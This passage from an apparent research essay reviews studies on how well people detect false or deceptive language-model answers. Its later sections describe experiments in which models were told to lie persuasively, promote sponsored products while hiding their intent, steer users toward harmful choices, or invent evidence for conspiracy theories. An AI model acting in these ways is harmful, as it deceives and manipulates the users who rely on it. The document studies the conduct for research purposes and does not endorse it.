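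An explanation might help more than a general warning, because it gives the reader something to examine. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta, whose responses were prepared in advance with real AI systems. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and each had two possible answers. Each participant answered eight questions after seeing Theta's responses, half of which were wrong. The responses included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

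| What the response included | Readers who agreed when Theta was right | Readers who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Readers who saw only an answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues chose questions because most people in a pilot study got them wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible than the true ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. About two-thirds of readers who saw only a wrong answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28 percent of those who also saw an explanation for it.

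Three of the twelve explanations that supported a wrong answer contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. A contradiction is an unusually good cue because readers can see that something in the text is false without any outside knowledge. Yet readers still agreed with the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

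### Help that lets the reader check

With warnings, explanations and contradictions, the reader still has only the model's text to judge, but a link or a search result can supply independent evidence.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. The benefit was modest, partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, most people who opened a source still got the answer wrong, even though the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

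Unless readers open a link, it is only another cue in the text. Some participants said that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although fewer of them agreed with Theta. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make a false answer look supported.

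Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, made the evidence harder to ignore. They asked 560 people to rate genuine and fabricated answers from three newer models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of what they found. The average accuracy ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

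| | Genuine | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Reader's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search result made readers doubt fabrications more, but not genuine answers. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and minor fabrications roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62 with supplied results and to 0.74 when readers did their own search. If the ratings followed bell curves with the published standard deviations, the AUC for minor fabrications would be about 0.63 from the text alone and 0.75 after a search. For major fabrications, it would rise from 0.80 to 0.88. These are rough estimates, because the published figures seem to describe each person's average over three answers rather than single ratings.

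The readers who saw only the answers rated fabrications higher than the corresponding group did in the 2024 experiment, at 3.66 versus 3.29 for minor fabrications and 3.01 versus 2.56 for major ones. This may be because newer models write more believable falsehoods, but the instructions for producing them had also changed.

People who had just searched still rated minor fabrications at 3.42, on the accurate side of the scale, even though about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. Some may have skimmed the results, or seen that the results confirmed most of the answer and missed the wrong detail. Searching for themselves also made people more confident in their ratings of genuine answers than being given results did.

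Both groups that saw search results also rated the model lower overall, on qualities such as competence and likability, than the group that saw none. The lower ratings were fair, because two-thirds of the answers were fabricated, but they suggest that a company could make its product more popular by making mistakes harder to find.

### Whether expertise helps

Most of these participants were members of the public answering questions outside their field. An expert might do better by recognizing a false statement or knowing which statements need checking.

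The experiments above offer little evidence that expertise helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but they measured expertise poorly. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each exam topic without help. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half of the questions right had an AUC of 0.60 and the others had 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people's estimates of their own knowledge are a weak measure of what they know. In the search experiment, Nahar and colleagues measured how much people enjoy analytical thinking, which is a matter of temperament, not knowledge. Those who enjoyed it more gave lower ratings to major fabrications but not to minor ones, yet they were more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer.

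In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers use AI tools in their own fields. Participants thought aloud for half an hour while working on tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarizing a paper. The team noted what led them to check or accept an answer.

Prior knowledge sometimes prompted a check. Two participants looked up a claim because it did not fit what they knew of the paper cited for it. Another became suspicious of a summary because it did not use the authors' own vocabulary. But a familiar name or concept could reassure people enough that they did not check. One participant noticed that a summary had given the wrong version of a model and let it pass because the difference did not matter for the task. Unfamiliarity also had mixed effects. One participant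 turned to the sources because she knew little about the topic, but another time she accepted an idea without checking because it was new to her.

The researchers also responded to cues that have little to do with accuracy. One liked the look of a list of references in academic format. Many assumed that an answer was relevant because its opening paragraph rephrased their question. One checked a quotation, found it genuine and did not check the next two. Another discarded a paper because a label wrongly described it as a systematic review. Visani Scozzi and colleagues did not count how many errors the participants missed, so the study cannot show whether experts catch more than other people. It does show that experts often decide whether to check an answer based on the same kind of surface impression that misleads other people.

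Lawyers are the best-known examples of experts who failed to check a language model's output. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin has since built a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI system, usually false citations. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

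According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most of these cases involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Legal training does not help much in spotting an invented citation by reading it, because a model can easily produce plausible names, a volume and a page, and no lawyer remembers every decision. Looking up the case takes moments and shows whether it exists, and Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool for this. The lawyers therefore failed mainly by trusting the text enough not to check.

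The database includes only false citations that reached a court and were noticed. It leaves out invented cases that lawyers found in a draft and removed, filings whose citations were all real, and false citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Without those numbers, we can't use it to calculate how often lawyers are fooled. Charlotin himself told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

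The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers now encounter fewer fabrications, and the decline isn't evidence that they have become better at noticing them.

The errors that remain may be harder to catch. Hicks describes AI-written briefs that cite a real case for a point it does not support, rely on a decision that a court has since set aside, or give up an argument that the client needed. To catch a misstated case, someone has to read it and understand what the court decided, because looking up the citation only confirms that the case exists. Catching a needless concession requires knowing what the client wanted. Expertise probably matters more for these errors than for invented citations, but only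 if the lawyer takes the time to use it.

### When people question an answer

People in experiments know they are supposed to judge accuracy, but in ordinary use a reader must first think to question the answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026), Biswas and Lin examined how often people did so in 98,007 real conversations with AI systems. Users had either shared these conversations publicly or agreed to have their chats collected.

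Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs, and had a language model classify the messages. Suppose an answer gives Friday as an application deadline and cites an official notice. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking the claim, one who replies that the notice gives Monday is challenging it, and one who carries on without questioning it is accepting it. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users checked or challenged it in 29 percent of these pairs and carried on in the rest.

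This measures how often users visibly expressed doubt, not whether they could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were correct, so users might have questioned mostly false ones, mostly true ones or a random selection. The records also omit anything people did outside the conversation, such as opening a link or searching the web, so some who seemed to accept an answer may have verified it elsewhere. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the classifier's "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such messages the classifier missed.

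The answers seldom gave users anything to check. About 32 percent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address. The method for finding these appeals was imprecise, and after allowing for false matches, Biswas and Lin put the share nearer 21 percent, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address. Answers that appealed to authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address. Some systems may have displayed sources that are missing from the saved conversations.

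An answer's wording only weakly predicted whether the user would question it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user would check it instead of accepting it were about 10 percent higher, and the odds of a challenge were about 4 percent higher. Users also checked and challenged answers more often when the model advised them to verify something or declined part of a request. But Biswas and Lin's predictions of users' reactions from such features alone had an AUC of only 0.55. The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted reactions slightly better, at 0.59.

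Users' doubts were also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five answers that users could have questioned, users questioned about 71 percent of the answers or more. Such conversations were more common when people began by asking for technical help (14 percent) or information (12 percent) than when they wanted help with writing (5 percent). One possible reason is that users often discover a technical error when they try the answer and it fails, while a false statement in a well-written paragraph may never cause a problem they notice.

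## Recognizing a dishonest advisor over several conversations

People tend to use the same language model repeatedly, so they can judge it by more than one answer. Someone who misses one lie might grow suspicious after several, especially on learning that the advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

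### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). In the first experiment, participants got 49 percent right, about the same as guessing.

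Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in short text messages, for up to five minutes per question, and answered each question again afterward. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, to lie if that helped, and to build rapport. Participants knew that the advisor might not always be correct.

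The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A *helpful* advisor argued for the correct answer all four times, a *mixed* one twice and an *unhelpful* one never. The participant had answered all four questions confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly, and each type of advisor agreed with the participant on two of them. In the fifth conversation the advisor always disagreed, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

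Some participants would have switched without any persuasion, because they had more or less guessed the first time. To allow for this, the researchers calculated a chance baseline from the participant's confidence in the original answer, c, on a scale from 0 to 1:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

The baseline rate of switching ranges from 50 percent for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant had been very unsure about, so the baseline averaged about 40 percent.

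The researchers also varied whether participants got feedback. After each conversation, some learned the correct answer, and therefore whether the advisor had been right, while others went straight to the next question.

### What a track record is worth

The table shows how often the model persuaded participants in the final conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's original answer | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
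|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Confident and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Confident and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Confident, correct or not | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, participants relied much less on an advisor that had misled them. Without feedback, an advisor that had argued for four false answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had argued for four true ones.

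In Experiment 2 nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a difference to appear. Experiment 3 was a harder test because its final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. That confidence averaged 95 percent, so the chance baseline was only about 3 percent. The researchers also randomly assigned its 420 participants to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments had taken place at different times. Without feedback, the unhelpful advisor did slightly better than the helpful one, but not significantly. Those two groups had only 97 people in total, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

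Even with feedback, the unhelpful advisor in Experiment 1 persuaded 61 percent of participants, well above the baseline. This may look gullible, but four failures need not destroy a person's trust in an advisor. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy with a standard statistical rule:

expected accuracy = (S × p + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

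Here p is the accuracy the person expected at the start, and S is the number of past observations that this expectation counts as. If someone expects 80 percent accuracy and counts that as ten observations, four straight failures lower the expected accuracy only to 8 ÷ 14, or 57 percent. A participant who was unsure of the answer might still reasonably follow such an advisor about half the time.

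Feedback also often has no visible effect. Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with advice from an AI system. After each decision, people learned whether the advice was correct and reported how accurate they expected the system to be in future. The reported expectation did not change in 67 percent of cases. When it did change, it moved in the direction of the feedback and, on average, by about as much as the rule recommended. In some of the cases with no reported change, people may have changed their expectations slightly but not bothered to record it.

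The effect of feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments does not show that anyone recognized dishonesty. In Experiment 3, some participants saw no conversation, only a one-line hint that stated the advisor's answer. With feedback, helpful hints persuaded 25 percent of them in the final round, and unhelpful hints persuaded 6 percent. The advisor's track record did not have a clearly smaller effect on participants who saw hints than on those who saw conversations. Participants could have learned that the advisor's answers were unreliable without recognizing that the advisor was dishonest.

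Participants also trusted the advisor before it had any record. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50 percent for human advisors. After a helpful record, it persuaded 90 percent, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a model starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their data only partly support this, because most claims in the first conversation were true, while only half of the final ones were. In a fairer comparison that they added later, a helpful record raised the model's success from 74 to 90 percent.

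### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

The results without feedback contradict earlier research with simpler forms of advice. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two briefly flashed boxes contained more dots. After each judgment, they heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisors and could revise their answer. Two advisors were right 80 percent of the time and two were right 60 percent. Over 500 trials, the more accurate advisors had more influence, even on participants who never learned whether an advisor was right.

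Pescetelli and Yeung propose that these participants used agreement with their own judgments as a substitute for feedback, giving most weight to the judgments they felt sure of. If you are certain of your answer, anyone who disagrees is probably wrong. Suppose a person is right with probability a and an advisor with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree this often:

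agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The participants were right about 71 percent of the time, so they would agree with the better advisors in about 62 percent of trials and with the worse ones in 54 percent. The difference is small, but perhaps large enough to notice over hundreds of trials. Judging advisors by agreement fails when people and their advisors make the same mistakes, because people will then trust advisors for agreeing with their errors.

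In Jones and colleagues' experiments, agreement could not help participants judge the advisor, because they had been right about exactly half of the first four questions. When a is 0.5, the formula gives 50 percent agreement whatever the advisor's accuracy, and the advisor did agree with each participant exactly half the time. Confidence did not help either, because participants were highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers.

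Whether people can use this method outside the laboratory depends on how often their confident beliefs are true. On these deliberately tricky questions, participants were wrong 45 percent of the time when they were at least 90 percent confident. Someone who asks a model about their own job or hometown can check its answers against more reliable knowledge. The experiments may therefore underestimate how quickly people would distrust a model that lied about familiar things, but they are probably a better guide to questions about unfamiliar things.

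People might also become warier over a longer series of questions, or when money is at stake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-question quiz that paid people for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while human persuaders did not. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers.

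### Doubting the claim but not the advisor

Even without feedback, participants were persuaded more often by true answers than by false ones. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, before the advisor had any record, it persuaded 88 percent of those who disagreed with it when its answer was true and 54 percent when it was false. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the figures without feedback were 81 and 48 percent. Trust built up over those four conversations could explain some of the gap, because true answers always came from helpful advisors and false ones from unhelpful advisors. The gap was small in the first conversation (65 versus 59 percent) and grew later.

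To remove the influence of the advisor's record, Jones and colleagues pooled first conversations from all four experiments with final ones from the three in which the final claim could be true or false. The model persuaded 81 percent of participants when arguing for true answers and 71 percent when arguing for false ones. They estimated that this advantage for true answers was about 1 percentage point among participants who were 50 percent confident in their original answer and 17 points among those who were 90 percent confident. Most of the difference came from participants who had originally been right, who resisted better the more confident they were. Confidence increased resistance much less among participants who had been wrong.

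The truth advantage appeared only when the model had to argue for its answer. In Experiment 3 without feedback, true hints persuaded 25 percent of those who disagreed, and false hints persuaded 32 percent. If the advantage existed only because people who know the right answer are harder to talk out of it, true hints should also have been more persuasive than false ones. Perhaps arguing for a false answer exposed weaknesses that a knowledgeable reader could recognize.

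Some of the advantage may also have come from the model conceding. It abandoned its assigned position in 8 percent of conversations when that position was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 when it was true. One question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, accounted for nearly half of these concessions. When the researchers excluded conversations with concessions, the pooled truth advantage fell from 10 points to about 8 and narrowly lost statistical significance (p = 0.053). They note that excluding these conversations could understate the advantage, because the model may have conceded to the participants who argued best. The advantage for confident participants remained.

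Participants who reported more study of physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly at first, but they were no better at resisting the advisor. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

Participants who resisted a false claim did not become warier of the advisor that had made it. In both experiments without feedback, unhelpful advisors were less successful than helpful ones in the first four conversations but just as successful in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. If so, readers who can tell true claims from false ones may still fail to identify a dishonest speaker.

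Experiment 4 compared the model with human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited adults online, replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, and assigned some participants to be advisors with the same instructions to persuade. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. In the final conversation, human advisors persuaded 65 percent of the time when their claim was true and 33 percent when it was false. GPT-5 persuaded 78 percent of the time when its claim was true and 63 percent when it was false.

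The truth advantage was therefore 32 points for people and 15 for the model. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.271), so the model's falsehoods may not have been harder to recognize. The model's truth advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.060). GPT-5 also never conceded in 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 had sometimes revealed its dishonesty by conceding. That alone might make newer models more persuasive when they lie.

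### Mistaken or lying?

A person who notices that an advisor is often wrong still needs to know why, because an advisor that makes honest mistakes may be dependable on easier questions, while a liar may be accurate until a lie becomes useful. If a question has only two options, even an advisor that always lies is informative, since a reader who recognizes the pattern can choose the other answer. People treat mistaken and lying advisors differently when told which one they have. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* cites evidence that people discount an eyewitness's testimony after learning that the witness had a longstanding grudge against the suspect.

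After the last conversation, Jones and colleagues asked participants how often the advisor had been wrong. They also asked two separate questions: how likely it was that the advisor had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely it was that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. In Experiment 1, the average ratings from 1 to 7 were:

| Advisor | Often wrong | Mistaken | Deceptive |
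|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Mixed | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Unhelpful | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Participants who received feedback could tell that the unhelpful advisor was often wrong, but they rated ignorance and malice as almost equally likely explanations. Because the falsehoods were deliberate, Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling the two apart.

The ratings give only limited support for this. Participants did not have to choose between the explanations, so someone who was sure that the advisor was lying might also agree that it "had incorrect information". Equal averages could also come from two groups, each convinced of a different explanation. The deception rating of 5.9 out of 7 is also high, although the question itself and a consent form that mentioned deception may have suggested the idea to participants.

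More importantly, no advisor in these experiments was honest but often mistaken. To measure how well people tell lies from errors, researchers would need to show them both and compare the ratings. Jones and colleagues' transcripts do contain some apparent errors. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother or rougher than a billiard ball of the same size, and GPT-5 repeatedly overstated Mount Everest's height severalfold, even when arguing for the correct answer. But participants rated each advisor as a whole, so we can't tell from the ratings how they reacted to these errors.

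Without feedback, participants rated the advisors inconsistently. In Experiment 2, they rated the unhelpful advisor less likely to be mistaken than the mixed one (4.1 versus 4.9), and their ratings of deceptiveness did not differ significantly. In Experiment 3, those who talked with an unhelpful advisor rated it more deceptive and less persuasive than a helpful one, but did not think it had been wrong significantly more often. Ratings of hints did not differ in this way, so something in the conversations may have made participants suspicious.

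Experiment 3 provides the best evidence in these experiments that people can sense dishonesty without knowing that the advice was false. The difference in how honest the advisors seemed would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001), but it did not appear in Experiment 2, which had a similar number of participants. The measured difference may also understate the true one, because even the helpful advisor in Experiment 3 argued for a false answer in the conversation just before the ratings. Any suspicion participants felt did not stop them from following the unhelpful advisor.

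The human advisors in Experiment 4 come closer to a comparison of lies with errors, because some believed what they were saying. All of them had answered the same questions beforehand, and the researchers assigned positions without regard to those answers. An advisor who argued for a false answer they had originally given was probably making an error, while one who argued against their own correct answer was probably lying. In the final conversation, their success rates were:

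| Advisor's own original answer | Arguing for a true claim | Arguing for a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the claim | 56% | 43% |
| Opposite of the claim | 74% | 26% |

Probable errors persuaded listeners 43 percent of the time, and probable lies 26 percent. Listeners may have sensed insincerity, but the liars may also have argued badly, perhaps because they found it hard to defend something they knew was wrong. Disbelieving a claim did not in itself make advisors less persuasive, since they did best when arguing for true claims they had originally rejected. The evidence that the truth advantage depended on the advisor's own view was borderline for final conversations (p = 0.051) and somewhat stronger when the researchers included earlier ones (p = 0.029). Jones and colleagues did not sort the model's false claims by whether it would have made them without instructions, so there is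 no equivalent comparison for the model.

The instructions also limit how far the results apply to models in ordinary use. A model that chose when to lie could do so only on topics the reader knew little about, and would then be harder to catch than an advisor that was wrong four times out of four. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are now old, and newer models might refuse such instructions more often or follow them more skillfully. The main result without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university, because Experiment 4 always gave feedback.

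### Noticing and still being persuaded

These experiments mostly measure whether people follow advice, not whether they detect dishonesty. In Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the unhelpful advisor's recommendations in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent of them had just adopted its answer. That choice may have been reasonable, since even the unhelpful advisor was right about half the time in that conversation.

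In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI assistant for hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems. Some assistants had a hidden aim of steering the user toward a harmful option, and some of those also had a list of psychological tactics. For purchases, users of either kind of manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option about twice as often as users of a neutral one. Most still called the manipulative assistant helpful (87 percent without the tactics and 79 percent with them), compared with 98 percent for the neutral assistant.

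Among people who used the manipulative assistant for purchases, 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29 percent of those whose assistant also used the tactics. No one said this about the neutral assistant. For personal problems, such comments were rarer and did not differ significantly between assistants. The true level of suspicion was probably higher, because people do not volunteer everything they notice. The percentages are also rough, because each group had only about 40 people.

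In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants each choose an e-book to keep, and asked them all whether they had noticed any bias. Participants used either an ordinary search page or one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are both newer than the models Jones and colleagues tested. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the model to promote those books, 61 percent of participants chose one, compared with 22 percent of those who used the search page. Only 22 percent of those the model had tried to persuade reported any bias. The published figures imply that about 10 percent also reported bias when the model merely listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions, so some of these reports may have been guesses.

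When Salvi and colleagues warned people about the promotion and labeled the sponsored books, participants became about twice as good at identifying which books the model had favored, but 56 percent still chose one, which was not significantly fewer. When the researchers instead told the model to hide its intent, reports of bias fell to 15 percent, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 41 percent. A study that measured only choices would have shown that the model persuaded fewer people when it hid its intent, but not that its bias was harder to detect. An earlier experiment with a GPT-4 shopping assistant, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), estimated that reversing the direction of steering would change the choices of about 36 percent of participants,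 whether or not they had noticed the steering.

A model can promote a book without saying anything false, so these studies cover deception more broadly, not just lying. Jones and colleagues' advisors, by contrast, almost always made a false statement when they misled someone. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 80 percent of the books named by people who noticed the open promotion were sponsored. Most of the people who didn't notice it had apparently not suspected the model, as truth-default theory would predict.

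## Whether true arguments persuade more than false ones

If people resist speakers who seem dishonest, persuasion experiments also provide evidence about whether readers can detect dishonesty in text. Readers who can detect it should then be harder to persuade when a model argues for something false than when the same model argues for something true. If its false arguments work equally well, readers presumably can't detect the dishonesty.

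The inference also assumes that the true and false claims were equally plausible to begin with. A simple equation shows how this can go wrong:

truth advantage = s × (f − t) + h

Here f is the share of readers who sense dishonesty in arguments for false claims, and t is the share who sense it in arguments for true ones. s is how much a reader's chance of being persuaded drops when they sense dishonesty, and h is any advantage true claims have for other reasons, such as what readers already know.

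Suppose half of readers sense dishonesty behind false claims, a fifth sense it behind true ones, and sensing it lowers the chance of persuasion by 20 percentage points. If the claims were otherwise equally persuasive, the true ones would persuade 6 percentage points more readers. This advantage would disappear if the false claims sounded more plausible and would persuade 6 points more readers when nobody sensed dishonesty. If the true claims were more plausible by that amount instead, they would have a 6-point advantage even among readers who sensed nothing.

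Sensing dishonesty may also do little to reduce persuasion, as Salvi and colleagues' work on warnings about sponsored books suggests. Arguments for true claims can themselves be dishonest, because a model told to win at any cost may invent evidence for them.

### Unequal starting points

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that when an AI system explained its verdicts on news headlines, its wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more than its right ones. The study collected 11,780 ratings from 589 people. Participants rated how true each headline seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, saw the AI system's feedback, and could then revise their rating. The feedback was either a bare verdict, such as "This is false", or a verdict with an explanation by GPT-3. With explanations, the difference in rating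 change between wrong and right verdicts was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They suggest that false explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler possibility is that readers already leaned toward the right answer, so wrong verdicts could move their ratings further. Suppose readers start at 3.5 for a true headline, on a scale from 1 to 5, and always move halfway toward the end that the feedback favors. A correct verdict raises their rating by 0.75 points, and an incorrect one lowers it by 1.25. The incorrect verdict then seems more persuasive by half a point, even though readers respond to both in the same way.

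A fairer comparison is between wrong verdicts with and without explanations. Wrong verdicts alone raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. This shows that explanations can make a false verdict more convincing, but not that readers failed to detect a lie. GPT-3 had only completed sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because", so it may not have represented the verdicts as wrong, in which case its explanations were errors rather than lies.

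Unequal starting points can also create the appearance of a large truth advantage. In the paid quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, people answered ten questions with two options each, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success, and had to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, chosen at random. (The study first appeared under another title, as Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), so the two papers are not independent evidence.)

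Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89 percent of the time when it was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85 and 35 percent. But people who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right, so many would have given the right answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is more informative. A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions:

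| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With arguments for right answers | With arguments for wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 70% | 78% | 62% | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% | 34% | 23% |

In percentage points, the human persuaders' true arguments raised accuracy as much as their false ones lowered it, while both models lowered it more than they raised it. The last two columns adjust for how far accuracy could move in each direction, dividing the gain by the share of questions that people got wrong alone and the loss by the share they got right. By this measure, all three persuaders did better when arguing for the truth. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that the high starting accuracy left less room for improvement. The gain from Claude's truthful arguments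 may be larger than the table shows. Accuracy with those arguments was 82 percent, but 89 percent chose Claude's answer, and with two options these figures should be equal.

Even this advantage is weak evidence that people sensed dishonesty. Many of the wrong answers people gave on their own were probably guesses, which are easy to change, while many of the right ones came from people who knew the answer.

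### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, made the starting points more equal. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the researchers told the model that it could invent evidence. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

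The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the same scale. The last column gives the share of the model's supporting claims that the fact-checker rated false when the model argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
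| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. Given the margin of error in the first experiment, the truth advantage could have been at most about 1 point. Among the newer models, Gemini was better at debunking, and Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting.

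After the conversation, participants in the first two experiments rated the model that promoted a theory as less adversarial than the one that debunked it, and said it gave stronger arguments and more new information. In the first experiment, trust in AI systems like ChatGPT rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a debunking model necessarily challenged their judgment. The paper reports the opposite result when all four experiments are pooled, with higher ratings and more trust after debunking, which contradicts its abstract. The newer models may have reversed the pattern, or the sentence reporting the pooled result may have swapped the two conditions.

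None of these questions asked whether the model was lying. The closest asked how biased it seemed, and in the first two experiments the answers did not differ significantly between promotion and debunking. In the second experiment, false claims made up 23 percent of GPT-4o's supporting claims when it promoted a theory and under 5 percent when it debunked one.

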